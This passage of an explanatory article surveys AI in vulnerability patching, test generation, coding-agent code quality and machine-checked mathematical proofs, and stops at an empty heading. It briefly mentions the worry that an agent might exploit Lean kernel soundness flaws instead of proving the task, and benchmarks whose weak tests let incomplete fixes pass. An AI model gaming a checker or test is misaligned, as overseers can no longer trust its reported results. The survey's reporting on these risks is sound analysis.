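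Companies fixed flaws in their own code much faster than open-source projects did. Anthropic released a tool for business customers that scans code and proposes fixes, and within three weeks customers had used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to the fact that a company can change its own code at once, while an open-source fix usually has to go through confidential disclosure and wait for a volunteer. But Anthropic gave no total for the flaws these companies found and no breakdown by severity, so the 2,100 can't be turned into a repair rate.

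In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) called the open-source data "fishy", found it weird that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic withholds them on the grounds that describing a flaw before its fix is widely installed would help attackers. It has since published details of some findings as their disclosure periods ended. For the others, it posts a cryptographic fingerprint, which lets outsiders check later that nobody has altered the record. These steps answer part of Schneier's complaint, but a fingerprint can't show whether an undisclosed flaw is real.

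### The count in November

In May, Coopersmith copied the project's totals for all severities to a security mailing list (*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, 2026). Anthropic (2026) gives the same totals for November 2.

| All severities | May 22 | November 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
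| Patched, as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower figure of 217 fixes, only 15 more than in September, while the number of candidates grew by 11,813. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) traces the discrepancy to different counting methods. VulnCheck counted the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. The broader count rose by 208 over the same two months, from the 421 reported in September in an earlier VulnCheck post, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026).

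The figure of 629 better measures how many flaws maintainers have closed. VulnCheck also compares its 217 with all 37,966 candidates, most of which have not been reported to any maintainer. As Cornelißen points out, VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. But even by Anthropic's count, seven of every eight reported flaws had no known patch.

VulnCheck's doubts about triage are better supported. Anthropic reports that 94.2% of reviewed findings were real, but the outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 findings, about a sixth of the total. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Garrity also found that Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same findings. Maintainers know how people use their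 software, which can't be learned from a crash or a block of code.

In October, Anthropic began offering projects a faster service that skips human review, leaving maintainers to triage the reports themselves. Gooding (2026), in *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*, reports that the service sends proposed fixes along with the flaws. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends it for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, because many others are overwhelmed. VulnCheck counted 34 published reports from the service about curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. The project had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed the other nine.

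### From finding to repair

Software flaws used to take much longer to find than to fix. Dark Reading's *Open Source Flaws Take Years to Find* describes an older GitHub study in which a flaw went unnoticed for more than four years on average, then took just over a month to fix. Now that AI models produce candidate flaws by the thousand, the steps after discovery cause the delay.

GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, tried putting more work into those steps before contacting anyone. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes their pilot, which reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), GitHub staff removed duplicates, then seven Microsoft researchers confirmed each flaw by hand and worked out a fix, spending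 about two days on each project. By November 15, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws and released 14 of the fixes.

Trail of Bits, which came second in the AI Cyber Challenge, also sends fixes to open-source projects. Its dashboard lists 2,036 potential bugs in 70 codebases. Maintainers have accepted fixes for 466 of them, or 23%, and another 213 fixes are awaiting a decision.

GitHub's 56% is far above the 23% at Trail of Bits and the 12% for Project Glasswing. Careful checking and a ready fix probably account for part of the gap, since a maintainer of the image-processing software ImageMagick said reading and understanding one report used to take 30 minutes to an hour. But GitHub's pilot also covered only six projects, all from a group it already funds, and the reports in the three programs vary in age and severity.

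Somebody still has to decide whether to accept a good fix. A maintainer of the networking library Netty told the pilot's organizers that finding flaws is no longer the bottleneck and that fixing them depends on maintainers' limited time. According to *Newsletter #017* (Gascón, 2026), volunteers do most of the security triage and patching for JavaScript software. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, stopped all its security work from September 17 to October 6 to give these volunteers a rest. It still published 34 vulnerability records in September, more than in any earlier month.

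## Generated tests and machine-written programs

A search for crashes misses programs that finish but give a wrong answer, such as the patched image library that drew the wrong colors. To catch such a fault, a test needs both an input and the correct output for it. By about 2010, software researchers had good tools for generating inputs, but people still had to supply the correct outputs.

### How Randoop and EvoSuite build tests

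Randoop, a tool for Java programs that dates from 2007, assembles tests out of random method calls. (A method is a named operation in a program, such as adding an item to a list.) It works in a loop:

1. Pick a method at random. Take its inputs from simple values such as 0, or from objects that earlier calls produced.
2. Add the call to an existing sequence of calls and run the result at once.
3. If the run breaks a rule that should hold in any Java program, such as that an object equals itself, report a fault.
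4. If the call fails for an ordinary reason, such as a missing input, don't build on that sequence. Otherwise keep it as material for longer ones.

EvoSuite, from 2011, starts with random sets of tests and measures how many branches of the program each set reaches. A branch is one of the paths a program can take at a decision. EvoSuite then recombines and alters the best sets over many generations. A set also gets partial credit for coming close to a branch. If reaching a branch requires a total above 100, a test that produces a total of 90 scores better than one that produces 10.

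Both tools can then run the finished tests and record what the program returns. Each recorded value becomes an assertion that later runs must satisfy. Testers call this a regression oracle, because it shows when a later edit changes the program's behavior. It doesn't show whether the original behavior was right, since neither tool has information about what the program was supposed to do. In the 2025 conference paper *Do LLMs Generate Useful Test Oracles?*, Molinelli, Di Grazia and colleagues call oracles the main bottleneck in automatic test generation. A formal specification could supply the right answers, but writing one takes a lot of work.

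### A discount at exactly 100

Suppose a shop takes 10% off every order from 100 upward, and a programmer types > instead of ≥:

```
double price(double total) {
    if (total > 100) return total * 0.9;
    return total;
}
```

An order of exactly 100 should cost 90, but the program charges 100. EvoSuite can cover both branches with one total on each side of the condition, such as 50 and 150, so it might never test 100. If it does, it records the wrong price as the expected result, asserting that price(100) must equal 100. That test passes until somebody fixes the program, then fails and makes the fix look like a bug.

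### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures how sensitive a set of tests is to errors. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. The changed copies are *mutants*, and a test that fails on a mutant "kills" it. The mutation score is

killed mutants / all mutants.

Here are four mutants of the discount function and the prices they give:

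| Version | price(50) | price(150) | price(100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program as written | 50 | 135 | 100 |
| > becomes < | 45 | 150 | 100 |
| × becomes ÷ | 50 | 166.67 | 100 |
| Last line returns 0 | 0 | 135 | 0 |
| > becomes ≥ | 50 | 135 | 90 |

Tests that record the program's prices for orders of 50 and 150 kill the first three mutants but not the last, for a score of 75%. Adding the recorded price for 100 kills the last mutant too and raises the score to 100%. But the last mutant is the correct program, so the new test enforces a mistake. The score measures how thoroughly the tests check for the program's current behavior, even where that behavior is wrong. Mutation testing is still useful to someone who knows the shop's rule, because the mutant that survives the first two tests draws attention to an order of exactly 100.

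### Language models as a source of correct outputs

A language model can guess what a program is for from its names and comments, which Randoop and EvoSuite can't do. To test how much this helps, Molinelli and colleagues collected 13,866 assertions that developers of 135 Java projects had written after September 1, 2024, too late to be in the models' training data. They deleted each assertion and had ten open-weight models write a replacement from the rest of the test and the code it called. The best models matched the original about 29% of the time. This underestimates how often they wrote an equivalent assertion, because only the text was compared, and two differently worded assertions can check the same thing.

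The researchers then computed mutation scores for one of the best models on four projects. Tests with the model's assertions scored 43% on average, against 45% with the developers' assertions and 19% with none. The model's average was close to the developers' largely because of one project, where the model scored 79% and the developers 61%. In the other three, the model was 4 to 11 points behind. The sample was also small. Of the model's 79 assertions, 32 didn't compile and 8 failed, leaving 39.

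Mutation testing needs tests that pass on the original program, so assertions that fail have to be dropped. In the shop example, however, this would remove "price(100) must equal 90", the only assertion that exposes the fault. Molinelli and colleagues checked their eight failures by hand and found that all eight were the model's mistakes, so dropping them hid no bugs. Even so, their scores are weak evidence of whether a model would notice a bug already in the code.

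Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*, recommend asking separately who proposed a test's input, who decided the expected output and what confirmed that decision. Some systems confirm the expected output by checking whether several generated answers agree, but the answers may all share the same misunderstanding.

*Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) uses 5,086 requirements from eight open-source projects, each paired with the test the project's developers had written for it. A requirement is a short scenario in ordinary language that describes a situation, a user's action and the expected result. The AI agent gets the requirement and the names of the relevant methods, but not the code that implements them, so it can't copy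 the program's behavior. The agent writes a test, which the researchers then run on the complete program and on a set of mutants.

They tried eight combinations of agent and model on 2,051 of the requirements, leaving out near-duplicates. OpenAI's Codex tool, running the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, had the highest rate of writing tests that passed on the real program, 82.8%. In 33.8% of its attempts, it produced a passing test that also killed every mutant the developers' test killed. The best result on that measure was 35.9%, by Anthropic's Claude Code with the model Sonnet 5.5.

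This standard is strict, since the developers' test killed about 120 mutants on average and a test that misses even one of them counts as a failure. Codex's passing tests killed 91% of these mutants on average, and Codex's success rate rises from 33.8% to 53.9% if a test may miss 5%. Even so, many tests passed while checking too little. GPT-6 Sol, a larger model than DeepSeek's, cost 4.9 times as much to run and scored 2.5 points lower.

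Qi and colleagues trace at least 90% of the tests that passed but were incomplete to requirements that left the setup ambiguous or the expected result unstated. For example, "Large orders get a discount" doesn't give the size of the discount, so a test that only checks whether the price went down would accept either 10% or 40% off. The developers knew the figure, but the agent would have had to find it elsewhere in the project or ask.

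### Tests as targets and rewards

Tests turned out to be at least as useful for producing programs as for checking them. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard benchmark for AI programming, contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. According to Epoch AI, a research group, a model gets a description of the problem and the code as it was before the developers fixed it, and writes a patch. The patch must pass both the tests that failed before the developers' fix and the tests that already passed.

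Developers can train a model with the same kind of marking. Suppose the model writes eight programs for one task, and each earns a reward r of 1 if it passes all the tests and 0 if it doesn't. In the method DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, what counts is how a program did compared with the others in its group:

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If three of the eight programs pass, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Each passing program gets A = +1.29 and each failing one gets −0.77, and training adjusts the model in proportion to A. When all eight pass or all eight fail, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the marks, so the tasks must be neither too easy nor too hard.

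Errors in the tests become errors in the reward. If the discount task has tests only for 50 and 150, a program that uses > earns the same reward as one that uses ≥. If the tests include the one that recorded 100 as the price of an order of 100, the faulty program, which uses >, earns 1 and the correct one earns 0.

Benchmarks have the same problem. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor on which the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Software engineers judged 249 of its 731 public tasks to be broken, and an AI-assisted review flagged 200. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, and others checked too little, so incomplete fixes could pass. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, so a model that passes 80.3% of them must be passing at least some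 broken ones. The company withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

Test suites are the strongest case so far of automated checking helping machines to design. But people wrote most of the tests, and the automated part was running them. Randoop and EvoSuite, which generate tests from a program's existing behavior, probably contributed little, because such tests can't describe a feature that doesn't exist yet. They are a good target when the new program should behave exactly like the old one, as in translating software from one programming language to another. Liang and colleagues describe translation systems that use the original program as the reference.

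Tests that AI agents write for themselves don't seem to explain their success either. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, analyzed 5,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified problems. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% of the problems and solved 71.8%. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Because these models differ in other ways, the researchers also gave four models instructions that encouraged or discouraged writing tests. The number of problems each model solved changed by at most 13 out of 500, and no change was statistically significant. The agents could still run the projects' existing tests, and the experiment didn't cover training.

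### How much code AI writes

Anthropic's model Claude now writes most of the company's code, and engineers there increasingly direct and review its work instead of writing code line by line. Claude's share measures the volume of code. It is a poor guide to the rest of the industry because Anthropic has more reason than most companies to use its own model.

Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would have needed to make each of 7,524 changes that contributors made to OpenAI's public Codex repository between April 2025 and June 2026. By these estimates, one contributor's output came to more than 24 hours of such an engineer's work on a small but growing share of days.

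Machines now design software, in the basic sense that they produce the program. How well they do it is harder to establish, because a test run doesn't show much of what makes a program well designed, including whether other programmers can understand the code and whether later changes will fit into it.

### Would maintainers accept the patches?

METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, had four maintainers from three software projects review 296 AI-written patches for *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). The maintainers did not know who or what had written the patches. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before.

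The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore treated a 68% acceptance rate as a perfect score. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some didn't solve the problem.

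METR doesn't present this as a limit on what AI can do, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after review. The newest of the five models tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Later models did better with both maintainers and tests.

In *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied design rules that maintainers apply but tests don't check, such as which part of a program should handle an error. They used a language model to extract the rules from old discussions of proposed changes, then checked by hand that the rules fit. The resulting benchmark has 495 problems and 1,787 rules. On its easier part, agents passed the tests for 70% to 76% of the problems. Across the whole benchmark, fewer than half of the solutions that passed the tests also met all the design rules, and passing the tests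 had almost no statistical connection with following the rules. Telling the agents which rules applied helped a little, but they still broke more than 30% of them.

One of their cases comes from Django, a widely used framework for building websites. A database query returned duplicates, and a developer fixed it with a command named distinct(). The patch passed all the tests and was merged, but developers later removed it because it failed with PostgreSQL, a common database. The problem stayed open for nearly ten years, until reviewers compared three solutions and chose a different fix. When the researchers gave the problem to an agent running Gemini 3 Pro, it also used distinct() and passed the tests. A person had made the same mistake first, so the case is stronger evidence about the tests than about AI. The study's weak point is that a language model decided whether each patch followed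 the rules.

### What happens when agents build on their own code

Poor structure tends to show only when somebody has to change the program. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 36 programming problems that grow in stages. The agent always continues from its own earlier code and never sees the tests. In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files, and later has to add other languages and new kinds of search. If it built Python into every part of the first version, it has a lot to rewrite.

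None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the stages, or 28.1% if tests carried over from earlier stages don't count. The researchers also measured *erosion*, the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already too complicated. They define the weight of a function f as

mass(f) = CC(f) × √(lines of code in f)

where CC, cyclomatic complexity, counts the separate paths through the function. Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with CC above 10. For example, a program might have one function with 20 paths and 100 lines (mass 200) and ten functions with 3 paths and 9 lines each (mass 9 apiece, 90 in all). Its erosion is 200/290, or 69%.

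Erosion rose during 77% of the runs. On average, the agents' code was twice as eroded as code from 473 open-source Python projects. Agents told to write clean code started with less erosion, but their code then declined as fast as it did without those instructions. GPT-5.5 had the lowest erosion, at 0.49, but newer models weren't always better. Erosion rose from 0.70 to 0.76 between Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7.

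Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, directly tested whether erosion causes trouble later. They removed working functions from real projects and had an agent write them again. They kept only versions that passed the existing tests, so the agent's code and the original human code behaved the same on those tests. An agent then worked on a further problem twice, starting once from the human version and once from the agent's.

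In 12 of 16 comparisons (four models on four benchmarks), agents solved fewer problems when building on agent-written code, by up to 13.1 percentage points. In the other four, they did as well or better with agent-written code, though the clearest of these results came from only 16 problems. The gap averaged about 4 points for bug fixes and 8 for restructuring existing code.

Standard measures of complexity mostly failed to explain the gap. The best predictors were small differences in how the code validated its input and handled errors. SlopCodeBench's erosion scores rest on the same kind of complexity measure, so this finding weakens the case for using them to forecast how hard code will be to maintain. Patel and colleagues had agents do all the follow-up work, so their result may not carry over to human programmers. The models they used, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, were also well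 behind the best by late 2026.

### Architecture that nobody reviews

The largest design decisions concern architecture, meaning how a system is divided into parts and which parts may depend on which. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, cite an argument by Konrad and colleagues that coding agents now make these decisions without anyone reviewing them. For example, an agent that needs to store data may add a database, and the person who asked for the feature may see only that it works. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) describes earlier work that called this "vibe architecting" and showed that changing only the wording of a request can produce differently structured systems for the same task.

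The best evidence from real projects is more reassuring. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, compared 74 Java projects that had adopted coding agents with 77 similar projects that showed no sign of adoption, from six months before adoption to six months after. They counted architectural smells, which are structural faults such as circular dependencies. Adoption increased the amount of code by 12.8%, while the number of smells barely changed (+1.1%, well within chance). Smells per thousand lines fell by 6.7%, but only because there were more lines.

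Those projects began with an architecture that people had designed, and people probably still reviewed many of the changes. SlopCodeBench's agents began with an empty folder and worked alone, which may explain much of the difference. Six months is also a short time for an architecture to decay. Code can get worse in smaller ways even while its architecture stays sound. Larsen and Moghaddam cite a study by He and colleagues of 806 projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor, in which code complexity rose by 41%.

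*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can take over the inspection of individual changes. According to the studies it cites, human reviewers mostly comment on surface defects and style, and the paper argues that design documents and dedicated reviews protect architecture better. This is a fair point about ordinary code review, but it depends on the documents being right. Ghimire and Damian checked 184 dependency rules that developers had written for their coding agents, and found that existing code already broke 33 of them on the day they were written. Later changes seldom broke a rule. Agents were involved in at most 14 of these later violations, too few to tell whether they break rules more often than people do.

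*Context Before Code* (2026) describes building two systems with AI agents. The agents quickly produced working prototypes and wrote most of the routine code, but making the systems stable took deliberate architectural decisions and repeated corrections. The engineers spent their time specifying the architecture, enforcing its limits, checking the results and monitoring the running software.

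## Machine-checked and machine-found proofs

Computers can check mathematical proofs more strictly than tests can check software. In a *formal proof*, every step is small enough for a computer to verify against the basic rules of logic. A false statement can pass only if the logic or the checking software has a flaw.

Finding a proof, unlike checking one, is the design work of mathematics. Programs were doing some of both by 1970, but for decades this had little effect on most mathematicians' work.

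### Proof assistants and their kernels

People write formal proofs in a proof assistant. The mathematician Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, names Lean as the most popular one among mathematicians. Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013 while he was at Microsoft. Here is a short Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem sum_even (m n : Nat)
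    (hm : ∃ a, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The first three lines state the theorem. The symbol ∃ means "there is", so the assumptions are that m is twice some number a and n is twice some number b, and the conclusion is that m + n is twice some number c. The proof starts after "by". The two "obtain" lines take a and b out of the assumptions. The last line gives a + b as c and leaves the remaining arithmetic to omega, a small program that solves problems of this type. Lean's website has a proof of about ten lines that every number above 1 has a prime factor, and a similar program completes most of it.

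Nobody has to trust omega, because it writes out a detailed proof and passes it to the *kernel*, the small part of Lean that checks every step. If omega has a bug, the worst result is a proof that the kernel rejects. The kernel checks proofs from a careless student or a language model in the same way, so it is the only part of the software that has to be right.

Kernels can have bugs too. The usual precaution, Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche*, is to export a proof and run it through several checkers written by different programmers, in the hope that they don't share a bug. For years people found very few serious bugs. Then AI models became good at looking for them, and in September 2026 the developers of Lean (2026) fixed three soundness flaws that AI testing had exposed, which could let the kernel accept false statements. Some users worried that an AI agent might exploit such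 a flaw instead of proving what it was asked to prove. Breitner has not seen an agent try this without being told to, but he built a checker, con-leche, that comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a false proof.

This reliability used to require a lot of human labor. In October 2023 Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, started translating a ten-page proof into Lean and thought it might take a week. It took nearly a month. Hartnett reports in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* that the hard parts went easily and the simple parts took a surprising amount of work. For example, Tao could simply assert on paper that three numbers above 1 add up to at least 3, but in Lean he had to find a library theorem for it. He also had to specify what kind of number each 3 was, because Lean treats an integer 3 and a real 3 as different objects.

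### Resolution and the growth of search

In 1956, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that found proofs for 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. It worked backward from each theorem, using rules of thumb to decide what to try.

In 1965 John Alan Robinson published *resolution*, a single rule that can replace most older inference rules. A program rewrites its premises as clauses, which are lists of claims joined by "or". When one clause contains a claim and another contains its negation, the program deletes both and joins what is left into a new clause. To prove a goal, it assumes the goal is false and looks for a contradiction.

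Suppose a program knows that n is divisible by 4 and that every multiple of 4 is even, and has to prove that n is even. It starts with three clauses:

1. n is not divisible by 4, or n is even.
2. n is divisible by 4.
3. n is not even. (This is the goal, negated.)

Clauses 1 and 2 combine to give "n is even". Combining that with clause 3 leaves an empty clause, which is a contradiction, so n must be even.

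If the goal follows from the axioms, resolution will find a proof given unlimited time, but the number of combinations can grow very quickly. If every pair of clauses gave a new clause, a program starting with three clauses would have 6 after one round and about 73 million after five. In practice most pairs don't combine, and good programs throw away duplicates. But an axiom about all numbers can combine with statements about any number, so new clauses seldom run out, and nearly all of them have nothing to do with the goal.

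### Narrow successes, 1976 to 2014

Provers therefore did best on problems with very few axioms. The Robbins conjecture, which dates from the 1930s, states that any system obeying three particular equations is a Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Good mathematicians had failed to prove it. In October 1996, EQP, a program by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory, proved it after searching for about eight days.

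Few research problems can be stated in three lines. A typical question in number theory rests on hundreds of earlier definitions and theorems, and a program searching from the axioms would have to work through all of them first. According to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI*, the theorems that mathematicians really cared about required too much complexity and creativity for such programs.

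In the other famous computer proofs of the period, people came up with the ideas and used computers to work through the cases. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-color theorem, which states that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring countries differ. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries, which a computer took over 1,000 hours to check. No reader could repeat the check by hand, and many mathematicians were unhappy about trusting a program written just for this proof. Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner removed that doubt in 2005 with a formal proof in Coq, another proof assistant.

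In 1998, Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a grocer's stack of oranges. After years of work, the referees were still only 99% certain that the proof was correct. Hales then organized a formal proof, which his team finished in 2014. It took about 20 work-years and runs to about 500,000 lines.

Reliable checkers thus existed for decades without leading to programs that could find interesting proofs. This counts against any simple claim that automating the checkable part of a field also leads to automated design. A proof assistant could instantly reject a bad step but did not help find a good one, and trying steps at random generated too many clauses to search. Formal proofs also took so much work to write that there were few examples to learn from.

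In 2017 Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, so that nobody would need to prove a standard theorem twice. According to Hales, it contains nearly 300,000 theorems, over 100,000 definitions and 2.5 million lines, from more than 700 contributors.

### Models that propose, checkers that mark

What had been missing was something to suggest good steps, and language models could do that. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, credits with pioneering the technique, writes its proofs directly in Lean. It works in a loop:

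1. A language model looks at an unfinished proof and suggests several next steps.
2. Lean tries each one. Steps that break a rule drop out, and the others leave a new goal to prove.
3. A search program picks the most promising goals and returns to step 1.
4. When a proof is complete, the steps that led to it become training data, and the model gets better at suggesting steps like them.

The filtering in step 2 makes a large difference. If a model gets 95% of its steps right, a 50-step proof has a 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, chance of containing no mistake. If a checker catches each mistake and the model gets up to five independent tries at every step, the chance of getting through all 50 is over 99.99%. This calculation overstates the benefit, because a step can be valid without helping to complete the proof. Lean can't detect such steps, so the model has to learn to recognize them from which proofs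 eventually succeeded.

Lean's proof checking is close to an ideal reward for training. Lean checks a proof quickly, is almost never wrong, and doesn't need a model solution, so the developers only have to supply problems. AlphaProof is the clearest case in any field of a checker that people built for their own use later being used to train a machine that designs solutions.

In July 2024 AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry attempted the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students. They solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold. People had translated the problems into Lean beforehand, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get nine hours for all six problems.

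A year later several systems reached gold level in different ways. Harmonic and ByteDance used formal proofs, and Lean's developers list both results among the milestones of July 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also reached gold, solving five of the six problems, but their models wrote ordinary prose, which people graded. AFP reported that in July 2026 two systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu got full marks.

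The 2025 results come close to a controlled comparison, since systems with and without Lean worked on the same problems and got similar scores. A proof assistant was evidently one good way to reach gold, but not the only one. Other kinds of automatic checking may still have helped, since DeepSeek and other companies had been training models on mathematics problems with known final answers. Comparing an answer with a key is also a machine check, though a much cruder one.

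### Proofs found in prose

In the spring of 2026, Lean still couldn't check most research mathematics because nobody had formalized the necessary definitions. Thang Luong, who leads a reasoning team at Google DeepMind, told Castelvecchi that only a handful of problems could be formalized and the rest needed natural language. In February, specialists had tested AI on questions from their own unpublished work. Nearly all the submitted solutions were in prose, and only one was verified in Lean.

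Even so, the models were already producing new mathematics. Liam Price, who had no mathematical training, used ChatGPT to solve a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1966 about sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Specialists had always started by translating the problem into probability theory. ChatGPT instead kept the problem in its original form and found a strategy that surprised them. Price's collaborator then used an automatic translator to certify the solution in Lean.

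In May an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Erdős stated in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Most experts believed a square grid was essentially the best arrangement, but the model found better ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* puts the gain at about one percent more pairs each time the number of points doubles, whereas the conjecture allowed almost no gain.

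OpenAI's *Model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* describes the model as a general-purpose reasoner, and outside mathematicians checked the proof. Some of them told Scientific American (*OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*) that the result was convincing partly because people had cleaned up the proof. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thinks experts could have found the counterexample if they had spent as long looking, but they believed the conjecture was true. Human researchers adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture within a week, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

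In July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. It states that if a map's Jacobian determinant, a quantity computed from the map, is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial map can undo it. The counterexample hardly needed a proof checker, because anyone can check it by working out the determinant and finding two inputs with the same output. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Tao called it extremely quick to verify and very unlikely to turn up by brute force. The problem is a sudoku in Wei's sense, hard to solve but easy to check, and people had failed to solve it even though they could easily have checked an answer.

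### Lean the next day

Over the summer of 2026, AI models became good at *autoformalization*, translating written proofs into Lean or a similar language. The formal versions of 26 textbooks that Meta had released in May were full of errors, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. In September an Anthropic model formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s with help from Richard Taylor. The formalization took 11 days and 13 million lines; by November Anthropic needed only 30 hours. Xena's *FLT* (2026) notes that the theorem was the last item on a 20-year-old list of 100 formalization challenges. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who writes the Xena blog, had been formalizing a different proof of the theorem.

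The startup Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that about a hundred mathematicians had proved over thousands of journal pages. The formalization is 43.1 million lines long, according to *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues. In the process, Axiom also found 96 errors, all minor, in 47 published papers.

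This let OpenAI attach formal proofs to new discoveries within a day. On October 18 one of its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a question from 1991 about waves. A wave can focus very sharply, and the conjecture is that it does so only briefly, so the focusing is much weaker at a typical moment. The proof also settles Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, two other central problems of the field, in every dimension. According to 张 (2026), in *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现*, the proof depends on a new auxiliary equation, and the Lean version was ready on October 19.

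Other OpenAI results followed the same order. On October 16 a model disproved the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption about the difficulty of certain logic puzzles that hundreds of papers had relied on. The Lean version followed the next day. In physics, a proof that pure Yang-Mills theory exists, which is part of a famous prize problem, dates from September 9, and the project's formal version was completed on October 16. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that, for an earlier group of results, the model found the arguments, people used it to write them up, and it then formalized them. The search for all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the company's ordinary prices.

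Lean came in after the discovery in these cases, so it can't have supplied the ideas. It may have helped to train the models, as it did with AlphaProof, but the dates show only that models became good at mathematics first and then made formal proofs much easier to produce. Translating the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean means filling in thousands of steps that the written proof leaves out, which already requires a lot of number theory.

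A formal version written after the original proof can also differ from it. In September, 10,000 OpenAI agents found that the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow can "blow up", a result that Quanta Magazine reported as checked in Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. In that case, the Lean check confirms the theorem as formalized but not the written argument.

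In early November, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a 2009 question about quantum computers. It used a research system that ran an unreleased Anthropic model and, according to The Quantum Insider, found the proof on the third day of a run. The result implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. The proof has a Lean certificate, but mathematicians would probably have accepted it without one, because human experts have also read and understood it.

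### The Riemann hypothesis

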